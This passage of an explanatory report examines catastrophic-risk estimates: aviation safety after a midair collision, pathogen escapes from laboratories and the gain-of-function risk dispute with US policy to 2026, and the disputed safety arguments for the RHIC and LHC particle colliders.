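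The FAA had also declined for years to require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB had pressed for it since 2008. In 2023 the FAA responded to another request by saying that its existing rules were adequate. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots seldom watched the tablets when flying low and could not hear the alerts through their helmets.

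In March 2025 the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends a public database of close encounters. The FAA would first have to define "close encounter", which had no standard definition before the accident.

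## High-containment laboratories and the risk of an escaped pathogen

Nobody has figures for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens comparable to airlines' counts of flights and crashes. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 38 laboratories worldwide with the highest level of containment in 2010 and 2011. The official number at the level below is unknown, but there are probably several thousand, with 1,362 in the United States alone in 2008. A laboratory accident is also harder to limit in size than the crash of an airliner carrying a few hundred people, because a pathogen that passes from person to person can multiply after it escapes.

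### Biosafety levels and the chain of infection

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from BSL-1 for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill to BSL-4 for deadly ones with no good vaccine or treatment. At BSL-2, staff wear gloves and use ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or create a mist. BSL-3 is for serious diseases that people can catch by breathing, so staff open samples only inside cabinets, and fans draw air into the room to keep contaminated air from leaking out. At BSL-4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

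Biosafety levels prescribe equipment and procedures but set no limit on how often these may fail. An aircraft manufacturer has to argue that a catastrophic failure will happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, while a BSL-3 laboratory has no such target for staff infections.

Several things usually have to go wrong before a laboratory accident harms the public.

| Step | Barriers against it |
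|---|---|
| A pathogen escapes from its container | Training, sealed containers, ventilated cabinets |
| It infects a worker | Masks or suits, vaccination, prompt treatment |
| The worker goes home infectious | Accident reports, health checks, isolation |
| The infection spreads outside | Testing, contact tracing, quarantine |

Most accidents end at the first or second step. But treatment, isolation and contact tracing depend on somebody noticing the exposure, and *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that the cause of many laboratory infections remains unknown or uncertain. A pathogen can also escape through the air, a drain or a parcel without infecting any staff.

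### Known and suspected escapes

The most damaging suspected case before COVID-19 is the 1977 influenza pandemic, when a strain that had died out in the 1950s reappeared in China and the Soviet Union. It spread around the world and, by one estimate, killed 700,000 people. Influenza viruses change constantly, but this one was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so somebody had probably kept it in a freezer. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) includes it among seven well-studied cases. Other researchers think a vaccine trial using live virus is a more likely cause than a laboratory accident. If they are right, people caused the pandemic, but containment did not fail, because the trial gave people the virus deliberately.

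In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, reportedly after workers removed an air filter and did not replace it. At least 66 people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, which limited the deaths.

SARS spreads between people and had killed nearly 800 by July 2003, when health authorities stopped the outbreak. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six laboratory escapes of the virus soon afterwards: one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China. The people infected in Singapore and Taiwan did not infect anyone else. In Beijing in 2004, a student who had worked at the laboratory infected her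 mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. Contact tracing and quarantine ended the outbreak after nine cases. Scientists at the Beijing laboratory had used material outside the BSL-3 area because they believed they had already killed the virus it contained.

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from an old drainage pipe into the soil at the site, and that construction vehicles had then carried it out. The organisations involved had discussed repairing the drains for years without agreeing who should pay. The outbreak harmed no people but cost the government and farmers nearly £150 million.

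Three incidents at American federal laboratories came to light in 2014, none of which made anyone ill. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent anthrax they believed dead to colleagues working with fewer precautions, and dozens of people may have been exposed. Another CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a dangerous strain and shipped it to a laboratory that tested it on chickens. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), smallpox vials from the 1950s turned up in a storeroom, and two still contained live virus.

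In Beijing and in all three American incidents, people did not know what they were handling. This mistake is a common-cause failure, meaning that it can defeat several safeguards at once. A worker who thinks a sample is harmless has no reason to use the cabinet, wear the mask or report a spill, so better masks and cabinets would have made little difference.

### Counting infections

From 2004 to 2010, laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape*. Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to others. This supports many experts' view that the risk of escape is low where regulation is strong. But with only 11 infections, the chance of each one spreading could still be as high as about one in four, by the 3/n rule. Most of the 11 were also bacterial infections that seldom pass between people, so they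 are weak evidence about how a pandemic virus would spread.

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a worldwide count of 309 infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff caused 69 per cent of the incidents. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks that led to outbreaks among the wider public. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports more than 50 documented accidental exposures to the most dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. One of these caused the last known death from smallpox, in Birmingham in 1978.

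Laboratory workers can become infected despite years of experience. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine incidents in which most of the people infected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. They may have become complacent, but experienced people may also do more of the dangerous work. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many hours experienced and less experienced workers each spent on that work.

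All these counts omit some accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that no existing list is complete, partly because the lists depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Reporting an accident may lead to an investigation and bad publicity, and a laboratory that doesn't report a harmless exposure will probably never be caught. Some accidents also do not have to be reported. NIH (2026) describes its current guidelines as covering only research with genetically engineered or synthetic material at institutions it supports. Other American rules require reports for a list of especially dangerous pathogens, but a laboratory accident can infect someone with a pathogen that neither set of rules covers.

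If laboratories report only one infection in five, the true infection rate is five times the recorded one. A pandemic is not necessarily five times as likely, because the unreported infections are probably those that did not spread. Counting them would raise the infection rate but lower the share of infections that spread. These two corrections cancel out if researchers take both numbers from the same record, but not if they take the infection rate from accident reports and the chance of spread from a model, as the best-known estimate of pandemic risk does.

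### The origin of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest disaster that may have started with a laboratory accident, but nobody has established whether the first human infection came from an animal or from research. The disease appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with markets that sold live wild animals and an institute that studied related bat viruses.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about the origin of COVID-19, according to a January 2025 memo that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained through a lawsuit. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes from the memo. The CIA had joined the FBI and the Energy Department in judging a research-related incident more likely, though only the FBI had more than low confidence. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured natural contact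 with an animal. Klepper (2025), in *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reported that the CIA's finding did not come from new intelligence. Officials were also planning to ask a panel of outside experts to examine the question, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released more documents and asserted the virus had come from a laboratory. Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records*, reported that nobody had independently verified the documents and that the agencies had still not reached a definitive conclusion. The World Health Organization's advisory group said in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal source, but it could not rule out a laboratory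 accident without information that China had not provided.

Research may therefore have caused no pandemics, one or two in the past 50 years, depending on whether it caused COVID-19 and the 1977 influenza. Even if it caused none, the rate could be as high as 6 per cent a year under the 3/n rule. All the estimates in the dispute below are lower than that, so the record cannot show which is right.

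### One in 10,000 or one in 33 billion

The dispute began with experiments on bird flu, of a kind often called gain-of-function research because they give a pathogen a new or stronger ability. The H5N1 strain had killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories, one led by the virologist Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered it to spread more easily between mammals. As *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains, they wanted to find genetic warning signs that health officials could look for in wild viruses. Critics feared an accident or misuse. In early 2012, influenza researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

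In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory working with a transmissible influenza virus would cause a pandemic. American BSL-3 laboratories working with especially dangerous pathogens had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby used earlier models to put the chance that one infected worker would start a wide outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic per year.

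The second number varies so much because people differ in how many others they infect. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. The outbreak dies out only if every chain of infection from the first case dies out. If everyone is about equally infectious, the chance q that this happens satisfies:

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

If each infected person infects 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5) and nobody intervenes, an outbreak that starts with one case has about a 42 per cent chance of dying out and a 58 per cent chance of becoming large. The chance of a large outbreak falls to about 7 per cent if the average is the same but three-quarters of infected people infect nobody and a few infect many.

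Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a pandemic of this kind would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Daniel Rozell, in a summary quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, puts the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The figure of 2,000 combines the smallest pandemic with the higher probability, and would be 200 with the lower probability.

A second estimate used the records of one NIH institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about one per 100 full-time years. This gave a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year. The national reports give a much lower infection rate per worker. About 10,600 people had approval to handle the listed pathogens in 2010, so 11 infections in seven years is roughly one per 6,800 worker-years. But many people with approval seldom entered a laboratory, while the institute counted hours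 of actual work. The institute's records may also have been more complete than the national reports.

Fouchier started from the same data as Lipsitch and Inglesby, but argued that the data did not apply to his laboratory. His staff worked in an enhanced BSL-3 laboratory with sealed cabinets, and had access to vaccination, antiviral drugs and an isolation ward. After allowing for these precautions, he calculated that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years.

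Fouchier was right that an average can mislead. Lipsitch and Inglesby used only four infections, mostly with bacteria, from many kinds of laboratory. With so few infections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the recorded rate to two and a half times that rate, but the two sides' estimates differ by far more. Fouchier's precautions would have to cut the risk by a factor of 3.3 million to lower it from one in 10,000 to one in 33 billion. Five precautions that each cut it by a factor of 20 would be roughly enough, but only if they failed independently.

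The precautions would not fail independently. Antiviral drugs and isolation both depend on the worker realising that an exposure has happened, and the same managers train the staff, maintain the cabinets and run the health checks. A mislabelled sample can lead people to skip nearly every precaution at once, as the incidents in Beijing and Atlanta showed. If this happens in only one of every 1,000 infections, the extra precautions cannot reduce the pandemic risk below one in 10 million per laboratory-year, which is 3,300 times Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion. The chance that his calculation contains a mistake is also far greater than one in 33 billion.

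A risk of one in 10 million would still be 1,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate, so good precautions could greatly reduce the danger even if Fouchier overstated their effect. For the same range of deaths, the expected toll would be between 0.2 and 140 deaths per laboratory-year. With Fouchier's figure, it would be at most one death in about 24 years.

### The government's own assessment

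In October 2014, after that summer's accidents, the American government stopped funding some of these experiments and commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon's analysis suggested a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a global pandemic. The analysis estimated that a laboratory outbreak of an unaltered influenza virus would kill 4 million to 80 million people. Gryphon cautioned that data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict firmly how often accidents would happen, and it mostly compared experiments with one another.

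*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends the estimate to the whole world by assuming that a quarter of the research is American. This gives a range of 0.008 to 0.4 per cent a year, excluding deliberate misuse. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* mentions a count of 14 laboratories doing such work on bird flu in 2017. At the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, 14 laboratories would have a combined risk of 0.14 to 1.4 per cent a year, which overlaps with the range based on Gryphon's work. If all 14 were as safe as Fouchier thought his was, their combined risk would be nearly 200,000 times smaller than the 0.008 per cent at the bottom of the Gryphon-based range. These estimates share some of their data, so the overlap is not independent confirmation, but Fouchier's figure still looks like an extreme outlier.

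### A small chance of a very large accident

Eight of the 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 were fatal. If each killed one person, laboratory accidents caused about 0.4 recorded deaths a year worldwide. The most optimistic combination of Gryphon's figures is a 0.002 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 4 million people, or an expected 80 deaths a year. This is about 220 times the recorded toll, and it covers only American research. Even if nine in ten deaths went unrecorded, the possible pandemic would still account for most of the expected harm. The expected pandemic deaths would equal the recorded toll only if the chance of the pandemic were about one in 11 million a year.

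The most pessimistic figures, a 0.1 per cent annual chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people, give an expected loss of 80,000 deaths a year. Even with that annual chance, there is a 95 per cent probability that American laboratories will cause no pandemic in 50 years. Their safety record would therefore probably look excellent for decades whether the risk was at the top or the bottom of Gryphon's range.

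A threshold based on individual risk would make a serious danger look negligible. Eighty expected deaths a year among eight billion people is an annual risk of one in 100 million for each person, one hundredth of the level that the UK's Health and Safety Executive calls broadly acceptable.

### Do the benefits justify the risk?

Supporters of the research argue that it prepares the world for natural pandemics, which are certain to come. Influenza pandemics have killed more than 50 million people since 1918, most of them in the first pandemic, for an average of about half a million deaths a year. If the experiments led to better vaccines or earlier warnings that cut this toll by 1 per cent, they would save about 5,000 lives a year. That is far more than the 80 expected deaths at the bottom of Gryphon's range but far fewer than the 80,000 at the top. The research could therefore be justified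 even if its risk is not negligible, but showing this would require reasonable estimates of both the risk and the benefit, and nobody has shown that the benefit is as large as 1 per cent.

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, set a stricter test based on the Nuremberg Code, the principles for research on people drawn up after the Nazi medical trials. They conclude that an experiment that endangers lives needs benefits that outweigh the danger and that safer methods cannot provide. Under this test, if researchers could have developed a vaccine without creating a more dangerous virus, supporters can count only what the risky experiment added, such as the time it saved. Supporters reply that safer methods cannot answer some questions about how a virus might evolve.

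### The rules in late 2026

The American government lifted its funding pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH responded that it would end support for such research in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest at least until the new policy was in place.

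The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, took more than 14 months to complete. It bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that might have such a result can go ahead only after an independent body reviews it and finds that it falls outside the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

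Good containment does not exempt an experiment from the ban, so a laboratory could not win approval with a calculation like Fouchier's. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such work, interprets the policy as prohibiting experiments of the kind Fouchier did. But the policy also has a cut-off, since research counts as having dangerous potential only if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" does not count. The policy gives no number for either phrase. Researchers first judge their own proposals, and the review body may check up to a quarter of those they declare harmless.

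Much of this is not yet in force. The review body is due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one place and 180 in another to issue their guidance, so it is due in either mid-November or mid-January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. Under it, research that NIH has already flagged stays on hold until the agency's own requirements are ready.

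Microbiologists object that the ban is too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the ban will impede the response to future outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer wants the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. The ban does not cover laboratories that receive no federal money, and the policy only encourages them to adopt similar oversight.

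NIH is separately trying to improve records of laboratory accidents. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing its guidelines on genetic engineering with a policy that covers all biohazards. Institutions would have to report any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 and any confirmed or possible laboratory infection, including infections with natural pathogens. The proposal is open for comment until 19 October. It would give analysts more complete counts of accidents, but they would also need the number of hours people work to calculate an accident rate.

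Other countries set their own rules. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) observed in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* that no international regulations or guidelines existed for deciding whether such experiments should go ahead. The World Health Organization has long had a biosafety manual and has since published guidance on risky research, but governments do not have to follow either. Smallpox is the main exception. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold the virus, and the organisation inspects both.

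## Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories often enough for analysts to count the infections. Analysts can't count accidents at particle colliders in the same way, because the ones that critics feared have never happened and the first would destroy the Earth. A collider drives beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. The dispute over safety was about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which started up in 2008. Physicists claimed that the risk from each was negligible, but they had only arguments to support this.

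*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, traces the controversy to a statement meant to reassure. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in Scientific American that RHIC could not credibly make a black hole, but he mentioned hypothetical particles called strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but reporters began asking about it. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger, and three others at CERN made their own calculation.

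### Three ways to destroy the Earth

The most destructive possibility was vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in several states, and its present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

A strangelet would be a lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If it were negatively charged, it would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them and grow until it had turned the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for such a disaster in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the report Brookhaven had requested. Strange matter would have to be stable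 in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collider would have to be able to make one, and the stable form of strange matter would have to be negatively charged. They considered each condition unlikely.

Critics also feared that a collider could make a microscopic black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most 10^-22 times as strong as a black hole requires. The question came up again with the LHC because two groups of theorists showed in 2001 that it might produce black holes if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances.

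### Collisions in nature

The main argument that colliders were safe was based on cosmic rays, particles from space, some of which have far more energy than any collider can supply. These particles have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, the argument went, one would already have happened.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983 to address the risk of vacuum decay. Jaffe and colleagues updated their count and estimated that about 10^47 collisions of iron nuclei had occurred at energies like RHIC's in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached the Earth by now. RHIC's designers expected 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a risk of at most about 2 × 10^-36 over the collider's lifetime. Gold nuclei are much rarer in cosmic rays than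 iron, so the limit for gold is 2 × 10^-26.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes on the Earth. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 programmes without a disaster are compatible with a risk as high as three in 100,000 for the next one. With 6.5 billion people alive, the expected loss could be nearly 200,000 deaths, so the safety argument needs evidence from larger targets than the Earth. The Sun has received the equivalent of a billion programmes, which lowers the limit to about 20 expected deaths, and all the stars in the visible universe have received about 10^31.

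But particles made by cosmic rays usually move much faster than those made in colliders. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it makes flies onward at great speed. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it could stop, and an uncharged black hole could pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle might be almost at rest and stay in the Earth. The Moon's survival, which the Brookhaven review relied on for strangelets, is therefore good evidence only if some of the strangelets made there would have slowed down intact.

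### Two in a billion a year

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that avoid this weakness. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, and any strangelet they made would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars. When that gas later collapsed into a star, the strangelet would destroy it in an explosion like a supernova.

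Let p be the chance that one collision of heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy makes a dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that the gas forming a star like the Sun would have collected about 10^16 × p strangelets in ten billion years. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10^16 × p stars a year. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in 1,000 years, and Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause no more than half that number without anyone noticing. So p is at most 10^-19. With 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC's risk of destroying the Earth is at most two in a billion per year.

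They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) pointed out that if the risk were two in a billion each year, RHIC would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake, describing a limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the planet as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them, and recalculated their limits. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the original version. Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in 2003.

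Kent multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion, to find how many expected deaths it allowed over RHIC's planned ten years.

| Evidence and assumptions | Highest risk allowed over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernova rate, rapid destruction of the Earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
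| Supernova rate, very slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, less favourable assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are upper limits on the risk, not estimates. Kent acknowledged that the true risk is zero if physicists' understanding of strange matter is correct. But he thought anyone who relies on a limit alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the limit. He doubted that a government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. De Rújula would have been right if Kent had presented the result as a forecast, but multiplying is a reasonable way to check whether the limit is low enough.

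The limits also slightly understate the possible risk from RHIC. Kent later noted that the lunar figures assumed cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its lifetime. The Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The usual 95 per cent confidence requires three expected strangelets, which makes each lunar limit three times weaker.

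British policy on radioactive waste required operators to keep reducing the risk of an event that might kill a few people until it fell below one in a million a year. Kent calculated that applying the same standard to a risk of killing everyone on Earth would require a limit of about 10^-15 a year, and a far lower one if future generations count. The only earlier threshold he discussed came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up.

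Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare collider risks with natural ones. An asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth perhaps once every 100 million to a billion years, so on this view an artificial risk well below one in a billion a year is acceptable. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die naturally. He conceded that a complete assessment would have to weigh the benefits of the research, including a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. Those benefits could justify taking a risk without making it negligible.

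### The probability that the argument fails

All the limits in the table assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that for very small risks this assumption matters more than the calculated number. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that people need for a decision is:

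P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, while the possibility that the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion. The total is about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported risk. It would still be one in a million if the report had declared the catastrophe impossible.

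The same arithmetic applies to a claim about a new airliner, but airlines can reduce their doubt by flying the plane. When a reported risk is already close to zero, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower, so the main concern is that a flawed argument has understated it. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, a flawed argument might also have overstated the risk.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Theory is the general science that the analysts rely on. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms it from within. A model applies theory to a particular case and may leave out something important. Calculation errors are often trivial, like the mismatch between imperial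 and metric units that led NASA to lose a Mars probe in 1999.

"Probing the Improbable" gives Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, as an example of a failed model. The designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model ignored the reactions of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were some of the world's best physicists and knew how much depended on the answer, yet they were wrong by a factor of two to four. An error of that size would hardly matter to a limit of two in a billion on the chance of a collider disaster. The case is still relevant because the designers left out a whole reaction, and nothing guarantees that the next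 omission will have so small an effect.

### How often are experts wrong?

Ord and colleagues found no reliable error rates for risk assessments, so they used figures from other fields. One statistical study suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff gave the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues thought one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable guess for risk analysts, who have more time and take more care.

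The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues takes around 30 steps. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.9999^30, or about 99.7 per cent. That leaves a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error, which is more than a million times the calculation's upper limit on the yearly risk.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because an argument can be wrong without a disaster following. The possibility of error adds more than two in a billion to the risk only if the chance of disaster, when the argument is wrong, is above about one in 1.5 million. Many errors would also be harmless. Dar and colleagues chose pessimistic values at several steps, so the limit might still hold despite a moderate mistake at one of them. Most of the rounding errors in the medical journals presumably did not change anyone's conclusions either.

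But the physicists' record includes serious errors. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test in 2007. Its designers had overlooked a simple imbalance of forces, and so had four engineering reviews. Reviewers who share the same training and drawings tend to overlook the same things, so four such reviews remove less doubt than four independent ones would.

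The strangelet argument also assumes that a dangerous strangelet would survive until a star could form around it. If it lasted more than about a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before then, supernova observations would provide no evidence about it, although one made at RHIC might still reach the surrounding matter and start to grow. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this gap, and Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) discussed others. These gaps do not make strangelets more likely to exist, but they remove the observational limit on the risk, so the case for safety again depends on theory.

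### Only survivors can look back

Five years after RHIC began running, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) described a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only observe that their own planet has survived. If cosmic rays destroyed most planets within 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would all live on lucky planets with unbroken records of survival. The Earth's long history therefore cannot show that such disasters are rare. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for anyone to observe the evidence also determine what the evidence looks like.

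The selection effect is less of a problem for strangelets and black holes, because astronomers can see that the other planets and many very old stars are intact. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and nobody can see it destroy something else before it arrives. The limit of 2 × 10^-36, by far the most impressive number in the Brookhaven review, relied on evidence that the selection effect undermines.

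Tegmark and Bostrom replaced it with an argument from the Earth's age. If vacuum decay often wiped out regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction reached their region. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They used estimates of when habitable planets form to calculate, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters strike any given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven review implied that natural collisions would cause a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion (10^-12) a year.

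Kent thought the correction was wrong too. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he argued that if planets face a constant danger only after they form, early and late planets are equally likely to survive long enough for observers to evolve. We could then learn nothing about the danger from the date of the Earth's formation. His objection is convincing for strangelets and black holes, which would be unlikely to threaten a planet before it formed. It seems weaker for vacuum decay, the case that most needed a new argument, because vacuum decay would destroy a region whether or not it contained planets.

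Kent also noted that under cautious assumptions the Brookhaven review supported a factor of only ten, not 1,000. Even if the rest of the reasoning holds, the limit then rises to one in ten billion a year, or about 0.6 expected deaths, which is still low. But the published limit for vacuum decay had risen from 2 × 10^-36 over ten years to 10^-12 a year without any new observations of the vacuum, and there was then a dispute over whether the new figure meant anything.

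### Three arguments against black holes

The argument that colliders won't make dangerous black holes changed even more. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues called it a "pipe dream" that any accelerator in the foreseeable future could come close to making one. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind this claim. A 2003 CERN study relied instead on Hawking radiation, a process that should make small black holes evaporate almost at once. But no experiment had confirmed that this process occurs, and in 2004 a respected theorist questioned it. CERN then commissioned more work.

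The result was *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Ord and colleagues praised the paper because it gives three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail.

Giddings and Mangano begin with evidence from several physical theories that microscopic black holes would decay. Ellis and colleagues explain that quantum mechanics also implies a black hole made from colliding particles can turn back into particles of the same kind.

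If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, most of them would carry an electric charge, since the quarks that formed them are charged. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, apparently without doing harm. Only neutral black holes could have passed through the Earth harmlessly and still be dangerous if a collider made slow-moving ones. But to become neutral, a black hole would have to shed its charge by a process closely related to Hawking radiation.

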